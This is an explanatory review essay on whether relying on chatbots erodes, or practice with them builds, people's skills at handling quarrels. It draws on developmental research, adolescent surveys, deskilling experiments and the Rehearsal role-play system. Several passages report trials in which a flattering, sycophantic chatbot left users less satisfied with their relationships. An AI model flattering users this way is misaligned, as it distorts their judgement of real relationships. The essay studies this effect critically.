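The Replika trial came closest to measuring skill. Guingrich and Graziano had participants rate their own social competence on the first and last days, but they don't report whether the two groups changed differently. Even a clear result would have needed caution because the ratings were self-reported. Akbulut and colleagues measured self-efficacy, a general belief in one's ability to cope, and found no difference between versions of the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues measured intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong, which would be useful in a quarrel. Three weeks with a flattering chatbot had no detectable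 effect on it compared with a neutral one (d = 0.01). But intellectual humility is an attitude, and people can sincerely report it on a questionnaire and still lose it in an argument.

The trials also surveyed only one person in each relationship. If Hannah became less satisfied with her sister Ruth after three weeks of talking to a flattering chatbot, she might be expecting more from Ruth, or she might be treating her worse and getting a cooler response. Hannah's answers alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking Ruth would help, and would require little more than another short survey.

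Most participants were well into adulthood, with an average age of 34 in the Replika trial and almost 40 in the one by Fang and colleagues. By that age, people have had hundreds of arguments with siblings, partners and colleagues, and a few weeks with a chatbot probably won't undo what they learned. The trials are much weaker evidence about 14-year-olds, who have had far fewer arguments.

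## How do young people learn to handle conflict, and what could chatbots replace?

By the time Hannah falls out with Joe, she has had years of practice at handling conflict, having grown up with a sister and argued with her parents about bedtimes and money. If chatbots do lasting harm to conflict skills, people who haven't yet had such arguments are most at risk. That assumes children learn to handle conflict by going through it. Psychologists have good evidence that these skills improve with age, but much less evidence about what improves them.

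### Soothing, coaching and squabbling

Babies can do little to calm themselves, so caregivers do it for them. In the 1980s, Edward Tronick and Jeffrey Cohn filmed mothers playing with infants of three to nine months. The pairs were out of step most of the time, but often got back in step within seconds. Tronick argued that infants learn from these small repairs that a bad moment can be mended, but this is an inference from the films, which show only how the pairs interacted.

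Once children can talk, parents can also teach them what to do with a feeling. In the 1990s, John Gottman, Lynn Katz and Carole Hooven studied 56 families with a child of four or five. Some of the parents named their child's anger or sadness and helped the child deal with it, which Gottman calls emotion coaching. By the age of eight, their children got on better with other children. Calm children may be easier to coach, so a trial by Sophie Havighurst and colleagues (2010) is more convincing. They randomly assigned 216 parents of preschoolers to a six-session course in emotion coaching or a waiting list. The trained parents coached more, and their children came to understand emotions better and had fewer behaviour problems.

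Typed comfort may not work as well as a parent's voice. Leslie Seltzer and colleagues (2012) put girls aged roughly 7 to 12 through a stressful test and then let some of them contact their mothers. Those who spoke to their mothers, by phone or in person, had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol afterwards. Those who used instant messages had levels similar to those of girls with no contact. Hormones are only part of feeling better, and children text more now than they did then. Still, if typed messages from their own mothers did so little, a text chatbot may not do much to soothe a child of that age.

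Small children get plenty of practice at handling quarrels and improve quickly. *The influence of children's emotional comprehension on peer conflict resolution strategies* compared three-, four- and five-year-olds. Average scores for positive strategies rose from 11.73 at age three to 18.57 at age five, a difference of about two and a half standard deviations. Only the five-year-olds had lower scores for negative strategies.

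Children learn what to do in a conflict before they actually do it. In 1995, Iskandar, Laursen and colleagues reported that preschoolers favoured negotiation in hypothetical disputes, though children that age often settle real ones by force or insistence. Questionnaires about hypothetical disputes can therefore make children look more skilled than they are.

### From snatching to negotiating

Robert Selman, a psychologist at Harvard, gave the best-known account of how children's negotiating changes. From the late 1970s, he interviewed children about disputes and watched them handle their own. He described four levels of negotiation, which depend on how well a child can take another person's perspective. At the lower levels, a child either tries to change the other person or gives way.

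Suppose Hannah and Ruth shared a bedroom as children, and Ruth liked to play music at night. The ages in the table are approximate.

| Level | Age | What the child can see | Changing the other person | Giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3–6 | Her own wish | Hannah grabs the speaker | Hannah hides under the duvet |
| 1 | 5–9 | Ruth wants something different | "Turn it off or I'm telling Mum" | Hannah does as Ruth says |
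| 2 | 7–12 | How she looks to Ruth | Hannah offers to tidy up if Ruth stops at nine | Hannah puts up with it tonight in return for quiet tomorrow |
| 3 | Adolescence onwards | Both sides, and what the quarrel does to them as sisters | They work out that Ruth needs music to fall asleep, and agree on headphones | (the two approaches merge) |

People who can negotiate at a higher level don't always do so. Hannah could probably give a friend level 3 advice about flatmates, but she still called Joe selfish. Selman therefore looked at what children do when they are upset as well as what they understand. With Lynn Hickey Schultz, he developed pair therapy, in which two children who struggle with friendships meet regularly with an adult who helps them settle their disputes with each other.

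Other research supports the general direction of Selman's levels. A 2001 meta-analysis by Brett Laursen, Brenda Finkelstein and Nancy Townsend Betts pooled studies of how people settle disputes with their peers. Coercion declined with age and gave way to negotiation and disengagement by late adolescence, according to *The dimensionality of the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory across age and relationships*. Disengagement includes dropping the subject or walking away, so some of this change doesn't bring people closer to solving the problem.

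*Age and Gender Differences in Peer Conflict* (2006) reports a similar pattern in 120 pupils from grades 4 and 8 (roughly ages 9 and 13), who responded to three imaginary disputes. The younger pupils favoured more aggressive tactics, while the older pupils favoured more cooperative strategies. But they also tended to report more conflict, so better skills don't necessarily mean fewer quarrels.

Within adolescence, age may matter less than who the other person is. In a 1994 review, Laursen and Andrew Collins found no dramatic shifts in conflict behaviour with age, but consistent differences between relationships and settings. A 15-year-old might negotiate patiently with a friend and slam a door on her father the same day. The review is compatible with the later meta-analysis because it covered only adolescence, while the meta-analysis also included children.

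### Parents, friends and partners

In 1998, Laursen, Katherine Coy and Collins pooled studies of teenagers' arguments with their parents. They found that the arguments became less frequent from early to late adolescence, but angrier from early to mid-adolescence.

Muriel van Doorn, Susan Branje and Wim Meeus (2011) surveyed 314 Dutch adolescents and both of their parents every year for four years about how they argued with each other. The adolescents were 13 on average at the start. Over time, they reported more problem-solving with their mothers, but not with their fathers. They also reported withdrawing from arguments more, though with mothers this increase was temporary. Both parents reported fewer attacks and outbursts of their own. Teenagers may therefore seem more skilled at conflict partly because their parents have become easier to argue with.

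*Parent-adolescent conflict*, a study of Vietnamese adolescents, describes family ties as closed-field relationships and friendships as open-field ones, which conflict can more easily break. As adolescents come to understand this difference, they tend to manage conflict more carefully with friends than with their parents. People who fear losing a friend might learn restraint, but they might also learn to say nothing.

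Teenagers in romantic relationships also have to deal with jealousy. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State, described filming teenage couples as they discussed it. Some teenagers denied feeling jealous, some immediately accused their partner, and others talked it through. When one partner tried to set a rule, the other might accept it or protest, and the first then had to respond. Ha thinks teenagers build up a range of responses this way and carry them into adulthood.

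An earlier study by Ha's group shows how hard it is to demonstrate lasting effects. *Do Conflict Resolution and Recovery Predict the Survival of Adolescents' Romantic Relationships?* (Ha, Overbeek and colleagues, 2013) followed 80 Dutch couples with an average age of 15 and a half. Each couple discussed two real points of conflict on camera, then talked about happy memories. The researchers coded the partners' emotions second by second and measured recovery by how much warmth, interest and humour returned. They contacted the couples once a year for three years, by which time 85% had split up. Neither how couples handled conflict nor how well they recovered predicted which ones would stay together.

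This result is weak evidence that the skills don't matter. With so few couples, the estimates were imprecise. Better problem-solving by boys was associated with a 24% lower risk of breaking up, but the data were compatible with anything from a 52% lower risk to a 21% higher one. The arguments were also mild, with partners showing about eight seconds of negative emotion in a discussion of four and a half minutes, compared with four seconds when they planned a party. Staying together is also a poor measure of skill at this age, because two 15-year-olds who part kindly after seven months may have handled their conflicts very well.

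### What in a quarrel does the teaching?

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) proposes that adolescents learn when they expect one reaction, get another, and have to revise their assumptions or behaviour. Hannah expected Joe to be ashamed, but he told her that she could have reminded him. If she learns from this, she might mention the next exam in advance. The report cites research on how adolescents learn from feedback, but its extension of that research to apologising or negotiating is mostly inference. Ha contributed to the report, which draws on consultations with experts, so it doesn't independently confirm Ha's view.

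This feedback could come from several parts of a quarrel, including the other person's reaction, which Ha emphasises, and the consequences, such as not speaking to a flatmate for three days. Researchers can't easily test either with a randomised experiment, because they can't assign teenagers to lose their friends.

A quarrel also makes people practise staying in a conversation while they are upset. Therapists who treat anxiety have good evidence that people become less afraid of a situation if they stay in it. By analogy, a teenager who gets through an angry conversation may find the next one less frightening, though I would not expect every quarrel to work like a therapy session. A chatbot could interfere if she turns to it whenever a conversation gets uncomfortable, but it could help if she uses it to calm down for ten minutes and then goes back.

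 Nobody appears to have tested it with quarrels.

How people recover from a disagreement may matter too. Jessica Salvatore and colleagues (2011) studied 73 young adults whom researchers had followed since birth. Those who had been securely attached to their caregivers as infants recovered better from a disagreement with a romantic partner. Couples were more likely to be together two years later if the participant's partner recovered well. The ability to recover may therefore start with the early soothing that Tronick filmed, although temperament could explain some of the link.

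The best causal evidence comes from an experiment with siblings. Julie Smith and Hildy Ross (2007) randomly assigned 48 families with children aged 5 to 10 to have the parents either learn to mediate quarrels or intervene as usual. Parents in the first group learned to set ground rules, help each child hear the other's side and leave the solution to the children. When the children were later observed negotiating by themselves, those with trained parents were less negative. They also knew more about their sibling's point of view, and the younger siblings gained most.

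Children in the comparison group also quarrelled but didn't learn as much from it. Guided practice with the actual opponent seems to have helped. This gives some support to the idea that a third party can build conflict skills, but the parents had both children in front of them, while a chatbot that gets only Hannah's account can't ask Joe for his.

### When conflict and friendship do harm

Many quarrels teach nothing useful. *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships* (Laursen and Hafen, 2009) distinguishes constructive conflicts, in which people cooperate and negotiate, from coercive ones, in which someone wins by anger or force. Laursen and Hafen found no evidence linking coercive conflict to good outcomes. In one study they cite, coercive conflict between siblings predicted a steeper rise in antisocial behaviour across early and middle adolescence.

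The quality of the relationship also matters. Ryan Adams and Laursen (2007) examined how the amount of conflict adolescents had with parents and friends related to their school grades, withdrawal and delinquency. In good relationships, adolescents with an average amount of conflict did as well as or better than those with none, but those with more than average did worse. In poor relationships, every increase in conflict went with worse outcomes. These are correlations, and struggling teenagers may provoke more arguments. Laursen and Hafen hypothesize that a few constructive conflicts provide most of the benefit. If they are right, teenagers who have good relationships with parents and friends could skip some arguments without losing much.

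Supportive friends can also do harm without quarrelling. Amanda Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller (2007) followed 813 pupils for six months to study co-rumination, the habit of going over problems together without moving towards a solution. Among girls, more co-rumination predicted closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Among boys, it predicted only closer friendships. Children with more symptoms also went on to co-ruminate more. In later research, Rebecca Schwartz-Mette and Rose found that co-rumination helped explain how such symptoms spread between adolescent friends, a risk that a chatbot does not pose because it has no symptoms of its own.

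Some relationships are dangerous. In a podcast from The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health, Ha discusses digital partner violence among adolescents, which can occur alongside violence offline. A teenager whose boyfriend threatens her is better off without more practice at negotiating with him, and a chatbot could replace it by helping her recognise the threats and tell an adult.

### Displacement and unrealistic expectations

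Writing in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* in 2026, Ha and colleagues describe two risks of teenagers relying on AI. As ASU News describes their argument, the first, relational displacement, occurs when adolescents talk to AI instead of other people, and so avoid difficult conversations they might learn from. Even asking AI for homework help can remove a reason to contact a classmate. The second, maladaptive relational learning, occurs when adolescents come to expect friends and partners to provide the same instant replies and steady validation as a chatbot. The researchers think this could make them more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems.

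Two of Ha's co-authors were high school students, aged 16 and 17. One of them, Susana Ortega, told ASU News that AI is "programmed to like you" and that constant satisfaction leaves nothing to learn from. Teenagers' testimony can help researchers decide what to study, but the article is an argument and doesn't measure whether anyone's skills declined.

It is easiest to imagine chatbots replacing other people as a source of advice. In *I take a deep breath first*, a study of adolescents in poor areas of Bogotá, participants described dealing with conflict by choosing the right moment to talk, negotiating, apologising and setting boundaries. They also asked friends, parents and teachers to advise them or mediate. A chatbot can readily take over the advising but not the conversation with the other person, though it can make that conversation easier to avoid.

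A 15-year-old who has told a friend's secret could ask a chatbot how to apologise, and then do it. She would miss any advice her mother might have given, but she would still have to face her friend. Or she could talk to the chatbot until she felt better and never raise the matter with her friend. Only the second case removes the friend's reaction, the distress and the repair. A survey of how often she uses chatbots for advice would not distinguish between the two cases.

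Evidence for either risk comes mostly from adults. People who gave up AI for two weeks met more people, and those who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used a neutral one. These findings make Ha's concerns plausible, but the effects were small and nobody has run a comparable trial with teenagers. Teenagers might be more affected because they have less experience of friendship to compare a chatbot with, but they might also learn quite quickly that friends and chatbots behave differently.

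Ha and colleagues accept that AI can help teenagers who have little other support, such as those who are disabled or LGBTQIA+, live in rural areas or have limited access to counselling. For such a teenager, a chatbot may replace a hostile parent or no one at all, rather than a wise friend. The researchers also think AI designed for adolescents could prompt them to reflect and direct them back towards other people. They call for more relationship education and counselling rather than a ban.

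The number of friends a teenager has may be a poor guide to whether they rely on AI. Alison Lee, who studies young people's relationships and AI, told the Center for the Developing Adolescent's panel that in one survey, the best predictor of problematic AI use was feeling unable to be open with others, for example because asking for help seemed like a burden. She had expected the most isolated respondents to report the most problematic use, but teenagers with many friends can also feel unable to be open. The finding also suggests that those who most need practice at difficult conversations may be the most tempted to avoid them.

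### Which came first?

*Not All AI Use Is Equal* surveyed 2,500 high school students in a less-developed region of China. Students who used AI for social and emotional purposes, or preferred it to people, reported more depression, anxiety and self-injurious thoughts and behaviours. These links were much weaker among students who were better at regulating their emotions. Using AI for information, practical tasks or evaluation was not linked to these problems.

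The researchers surveyed the students only once, so the study can't establish that emotional use of AI harms teenagers or that regulation skills protect them. Unhappy students may turn to AI because they are unhappy. Emotional use was also more common among students who had disadvantaged families or whose peers victimised them, and either problem could cause both the unhappiness and the AI use.

A made-up example shows how strong the second effect could be. Take 1,000 students, 200 of whom are bullied. Half of the bullied students talk to chatbots about their feelings, and half are depressed. Among the other 800, a tenth talk to chatbots about their feelings, and a tenth are depressed. Suppose that, within each group, chatbot users are as likely to be depressed as non-users. Overall, 58 of the 180 users (32%) would be depressed, compared with 122 of the 820 non-users (15%). Chatbot users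 would have about twice the rate of depression even though using chatbots had no effect on it. Researchers can adjust for causes such as bullying only if they think to measure them.

The finding about regulation skills is just as hard to interpret. Good skills might protect students from harm, or students with good skills might use AI differently, perhaps by asking how to reply to a friend instead of retelling the quarrel. Heavy AI use might also have weakened some students' skills before the survey measured them. Measuring skills before students start using AI to manage emotions would help to separate these explanations.

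Research on Snapchat's My AI, the chatbot from the Singapore venting experiment, has similar limits. In *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs (2025) surveyed 303 Belgian adolescents in 2023, about 70% of whom had used My AI. With each extra year of age, the odds of never having used it rose by 39%, and the positive feelings users reported afterwards fell by 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

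Strong feelings were uncommon in chats with My AI. Positive feelings averaged 2.04 out of 5 and negative feelings 1.58. Vanhoffelen and colleagues note that younger adolescents generally feel more positive, which could explain the age difference. They also cite a Danish survey in which students who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than non-users. Again, it is unclear whether the conversations made students lonelier or lonelier students sought them out.

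Studies that follow the same people over time can at least show what changes first. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed several thousand Chinese adolescents twice. Those with more mental health problems at the start became more dependent on AI, but dependence at the start did not predict more mental health problems later. This suggests that distress leads to dependence on AI more than the reverse, though a harm that takes years to develop would not show up in two surveys. The study also did not measure how the adolescents handled conflict.

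Ha is leading a study that could come closer. With funding from the US National Institute of Mental Health, the researchers plan to follow 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for 18 months. They were still recruiting when ASU News described the project. Participants will share data from their phones, so the researchers won't have to rely on teenagers' memories of what they did online. Including partners could also reveal whether someone who feels calmer after consulting a chatbot is any easier to argue with. The study won't randomly assign anyone to use AI, so it can't fully establish cause and effect, but it could show whether chatbot use tends to rise before a couple's arguments get worse or only afterwards.

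## Does relying on a chatbot weaken skills a person already has?

Hannah has known how to apologise since she and Ruth shared a bedroom. Suppose she asks a chatbot to write her apology to Joe, and for the next year does the same whenever she upsets someone. The worry is that she will then be worse at apologising without help than she is today.

Relying on a chatbot could weaken a person's conflict skills if those skills need practice to last. Someone who takes every quarrel to a chatbot hands over some of that practice, such as working out why the other person is hurt and finding the words to say so. The skills would fade only if the chatbot took over the practice that maintained them and the person learned too little from its replies to make up for the loss.

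Some people in business already make this argument. In *The rise of ‘social offloading’*, Munis (2026) quotes Leena Rinne, an executive at the training company Skillsoft, who warns that people who always ask AI how to answer their boss don't learn to deal with the boss. Rinne gives no data, and Skillsoft sells an AI tool for rehearsing difficult conversations. Her example also concerns a skill the employee never had, which is a different problem from Hannah's.

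### Losing a skill, never learning it or doubting it

Doctors have names for some of these problems. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" for gradually losing an ability someone already has, and "never-skilling" for failing to develop one because AI did the thinking that would have built it. "Mis-skilling" means learning a distorted skill from wrong or biased AI output.

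Hannah's case would be deskilling. A 14-year-old whose chatbot has written all her apologies might never learn to write one, and most of the concern about adolescents is about skills they never learn. Mis-skilling could happen to someone who spends a year with a flattering chatbot and gets good at explaining why every quarrel was the other person's fault.

Hannah could also keep the skill but stop believing she has it. This would look much like losing the skill, because in both cases she would reach for her phone before knocking on Joe's door. Telling the two apart would require comparing how well she does without the chatbot before and after she began relying on it.

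### Do skills fade without practice?

Skills generally weaken when people stop using them. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of people who had learned a task and then stopped practising. Performance barely changed at first, but after a year it had fallen by more than a standard deviation. But many of these people had only just learned the task, whereas Hannah has years of practice.

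Some evidence suggests that professionals lose skills when they work with AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in who came for the test could explain part of the drop. In a survey described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

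Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) accept that offloading can wear down learned skills but think basic cognitive abilities are probably more resilient. They point out that training on a cognitive task mostly improves performance on that task alone, which suggests that the underlying abilities resist change. By the same logic, Hannah should still be able to imagine what Joe feels after a year of using a chatbot for her apologies, though she might get worse at apologizing without making excuses.

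### Does a chatbot take over the practice?

Relying on a chatbot for schoolwork often does weaken students' skills. Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI can easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of the material. Rismanchian, the analysis's first author, told FutureEd that the same might be happening in writing and science.

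A student who gives homework to ChatGPT skips practice that would otherwise have happened, because a teacher set the work. But no one requires Hannah to talk to Joe after a quarrel, and she might have avoided him for a week. If a chatbot gets her to talk to him, she practises more than she would have done alone. In *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026), many of the people interviewed about using AI for relationship advice said they turned to it as a last resort. One asked it only when she had no ideas of her own.

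The amount of practice someone gives up also depends on what they ask for. Arie Nadler, a social psychologist at Tel Aviv University, distinguishes autonomy-oriented help, which gives people the means to solve a problem themselves, from dependency-oriented help, which solves it for them. Education researchers make much the same distinction between instrumental help-seeking, where a student asks for just enough help to carry on, and executive help-seeking, where the student wants someone else to do the work.

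| What Hannah asks | What the chatbot contributes | What she still practises |
|---|---|---|
| "Write an apology to Joe for calling him selfish." | What to admit, and all the wording | Sending it and facing Joe afterwards |
| "How do I apologise without dropping my complaint about the noise?" | The advice to own the insult first and raise the noise separately | Applying this to what she said, finding the words, talking to Joe |
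| "Here's my apology. Does any of it sound like an excuse?" | A warning about "but I was exhausted" | Everything except spotting that phrase |

The ready-made apology is dependency-oriented help, and the other two requests are for autonomy-oriented help. But what Hannah learns also depends on how she uses the reply. She could read good advice and forget it, or she could study the ready-made apology and notice why it works. Similarly, Maggie, one of Wan and Hwang's interviewees, noticed that the AI's replies opened with empathy, then gave reasons, then made suggestions. She began to acknowledge other people's good intentions before saying what she thought.

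Customer support agents, whose job includes dealing with annoyed strangers, also seem to learn from ready-made wording. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. During outages, when the suggestions stopped, agents were still more productive than before they had the tool. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* treats the outage results as evidence that the system did not deskill the workforce.

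This is the best evidence against the skill-loss argument, because it comes from ordinary use in a job that involves talking to people. But it fits Hannah less well than it first appears. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Hannah has been apologising for most of her life, so she may be more like the experienced agents. Issues resolved per hour is also a measure of efficiency, and agents don't have to maintain a relationship with the customer afterwards.

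### What happens when the help stops?

Experiments on school and laboratory tasks test unaided performance more directly. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version or no AI while they practised mathematics. Practice grades rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor largely avoided this harm.

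The tutoring version gave hints but not answers, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Its users did far better during practice than students who practised alone, but only about as well on the test. So autonomy-oriented help prevented the damage without adding to what students learned. These students were also learning new material, so the experiment is evidence about never-skilling.

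*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of experiments with adults who are closer to Hannah, because most of them could already do the task. One group worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The other group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which participants could skip without penalty.

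| Task | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the gap between the groups. The researchers had dropped people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The improved experiment used a proper pretest, and the gap in solved problems shrank to six points, while the gap in skipping was no longer statistically reliable.

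Within the AI group, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. This fits Nadler's distinction, but people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, well above the group that never had access to it, so people's choices probably partly reflected their ability or motivation.

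The people without AI had just had more practice, and the people with AI may have become less willing to struggle. Forgetting doesn't explain the difference, because a quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a task should take, so unaided work feels like more effort. They tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours, let alone whether it builds up over months.

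### A high score with help can mislead

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) reported that participants who scored higher with an AI coach tended to score lower without it. They played the end of a game of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs, while the coach answered their questions. They then played two similar endings alone. Among the 97 who finished every round, the rank correlation between assisted and unassisted scores was −0.307, where −1 would mean that the rankings were exactly reversed.

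On average, the coach did not make people worse at playing without it. The study also had 100 people who played without a coach throughout, and in the unaided rounds, people who had used the coach held 0.25 more discs out of 64 than that group, a difference well within chance. The negative correlation shows that performance with help was a poor guide to performance without it, but it is not proof that AI help weakens skill.

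How people talked to the coach helps explain the pattern. Players who often asked for the next move did better while they had help but worse afterwards. Those who often explained their own thinking did better afterwards, and the players who did so in at least 40% of their messages beat the no-AI group by 1.78 discs. One player, whose messages were "where?!" followed by "now?" four times, narrowly won with the coach and then did badly alone. Another, who complained that the coach was "not helpful", asked it about general principles and lost heavily while using it, then tied for the best unaided score in the study.

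These are also correlations, and people who like to reason about a board might have improved anyway. Li and colleagues found that each player's first move and self-rated skill didn't explain the link, but neither measure predicted later scores well.

### Why quarrels may be different

Hannah can't delegate as much of a quarrel to a chatbot as she can of a worksheet. When Joe answers back in the hallway, she has about a second to reply, so a chatbot can help her before or after the conversation, but she still gets practice during it. People who quarrel mainly by text should be at greater risk of losing the skill, because a chatbot can draft every message for them. People also have small disagreements that they don't take to a chatbot, such as whose turn it is to clean the sink, and these may be enough to maintain a well-learned skill.

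However, a decline in conflict skills would be harder to notice than a decline in fraction skills. Liu and colleagues showed people the correct solution whenever they got a fraction problem wrong. If Hannah's apology sounded grudging, Joe might say "it's fine" and stay hurt for a month, and she would never find out how it had sounded.

Lack of knowledge is also rarely the main obstacle. Hannah knew that "selfish" was unfair almost as soon as she said it, but she finds it hard to stand in front of Joe, embarrassed and still rather angry, and say so. The findings about giving up may therefore matter more for quarrels than those about wrong answers. If Hannah gets used to feeling better within minutes, half an hour of awkward conversation may seem like too much. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants expected talking to a friend to take extra effort, which fits this idea, but none of them had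 to face an opponent.

### What users say about their own skills

Wan and Hwang's interviews are the most direct evidence about people who use AI for conflicts. They spoke to 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on dealing with others. In close relationships, participants generally disliked using the AI's wording and put its ideas in their own words instead. This gives them more practice than copying the AI's wording would.

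About half of the users saw little or no effect on their relationships, but most of these still wanted to keep using AI, for example because it calmed them down. The rest said AI had really helped, and they tended to use it less over time. Some had become wary of relying on it too much, while others felt they had learned what they needed. Jimmy, one of the latter, had asked AI to interpret hints from the woman who became his girlfriend, and said he could now handle similar situations on his own.

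Wan and Hwang call this a self-limiting dynamic, and it is the opposite of what the skill-loss argument implies. Another possible explanation is that someone whose relationship is going well has fewer problems to ask about, whether or not they learned anything. The researchers interviewed each person once and didn't test anyone's skills, and people who had come to depend heavily on AI might not have volunteered to talk about it. A few participants also thought that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems, in which case having fewer conflicts wouldn't be a sign of better skills.

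Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging findings in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. They collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. Some participants said their abilities had weakened, including a programmer who now mostly reviewed code instead of writing it.

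The evidence on social skills is thinner. A few dependent users described relying on chatbots emotionally, including one who felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious. But the reports of failing social skills came from bystanders. One knew a person who couldn't communicate without asking a chatbot what to say. Bystanders may notice things that users miss, but they may also blame the chatbot for existing shyness. One dependent user, by contrast, said a chatbot's feedback had made them more sociable and better at communicating.

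### Confidence can move separately from skill

Several dependent users in Milton and colleagues' study doubted themselves more than they thought was reasonable. One felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn new things without it. Coco, one of Wan and Hwang's interviewees, wondered whether she would still communicate well if she stopped using AI, and whether people would accept the real her.

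In the experiments, help tended to make people overconfident. After playing alone, Othello players who had used the coach rated their success higher than the no-AI group did (2.95 compared with 2.51 out of 7), although they had played no better. Students who used AI in the mathematics experiment were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Wharton's online journal, Knowledge at Wharton. Perhaps people feel capable just after succeeding with help and lose that feeling once they have to start something alone. Milton and colleagues' quotations also come from people who already felt dependent or knew someone who was, so they are bound to include more doubt than typical users would express.

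Either error could eventually affect the skill. If Hannah wrongly thinks she can't apologise without help, she will ask the chatbot every time and get less practice. If she wrongly thinks a year of polished messages has made her good at apologising, she may not prepare for a conversation she has to have in person.

### A trial that could settle it

None of these studies tested how people handle real conflicts on their own after months of ordinary chatbot use. Neither did the trials on relationships and loneliness, the longest of which ran for five weeks. A better trial would start with adults who don't yet take their quarrels to a chatbot. Researchers would encourage a random half to do so for six months in whatever way they liked, and ask the other half not to. Both groups could still use AI for everything else. A third group could use a chatbot that coaches but doesn't write messages for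 them, like the mathematics tutor. The researchers would have to leave out anyone in a violent relationship.

Each participant would have a filmed dispute with a trained actor, without a phone, before and after the six months. Raters who didn't know which group the participant was in would score how well the participant stayed calm, understood the other side, stated their needs and made amends. The final test should come a week or two after everyone has stopped using chatbots for conflicts, since Liu and colleagues' results may partly reflect irritation at having just lost a tool. Because role-play differs from a real quarrel, a flatmate or partner should also report each month on how actual disagreements went. Participants would also rate their own confidence.

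If the chatbot users' scores fell below where they started while the other group's held steady, they would have lost skill. If their scores stayed level while the other group improved, they would have missed out on learning. If both groups' scores stayed level but the chatbot users became less confident, they would have come to doubt a skill they still had.

Researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots. If they also tested everyone at the start, and those scores correlated at 0.6 with the final ones, the number would fall by 36% (0.6 squared), to about 250. But some people would ignore their instructions, and if that halved the difference between the groups, the trial would need four times as many participants.

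## Can practice with a chatbot teach conflict skills?

Hannah could ask a chatbot to play Joe rather than write her apology. She would say what she wanted to tell him, the simulated Joe would reply, and if she called him selfish again, she could start over without hurting anyone. Negotiation teachers have used role-play like this for decades, but it requires a skilled partner, which most people don't have. Several research groups have built chatbots to act as that partner. Some groups also tested people afterwards without the chatbot, which studies of everyday use rarely do.

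### Rehearsing a quarrel

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that lets people practise disputes with a simulated opponent. It runs on GPT-4 and follows the Interests-Rights-Power framework, which William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg set out in 1988. The framework sorts what people say in a dispute into talk about what each side needs (interests), appeals to a rule or a standard of fairness (rights), and threats or accusations (power). Brett and two colleagues later extended the list to eight strategies.

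| Strategy | Type | What Hannah might say to Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Cooperative | "I was scared of failing. Was that the only night your friends could come?" |
| Positive expectations | Cooperative | "We usually get on, so I think we can sort this out." |
| Proposal | Cooperative | "Could we put exam dates on the fridge?" |
| Concession | Cooperative | "All right, Fridays are fine." |
| Facts | Neutral | "The music stopped at two." |
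| Procedural | Neutral | "Can we talk about this after dinner?" |
| Rights | Competitive | "The lease says no noise after eleven." |
| Power | Competitive | "Do it again and I'll ring the landlord." |

The framework recommends relying mainly on interests, because threats tend to provoke threats. It counts any appeal to a rule as competitive, which seems harsh on Hannah if she and Joe did agree on quiet hours. It also assumes that both people want a solution, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that it doesn't suit dangerous conflicts.

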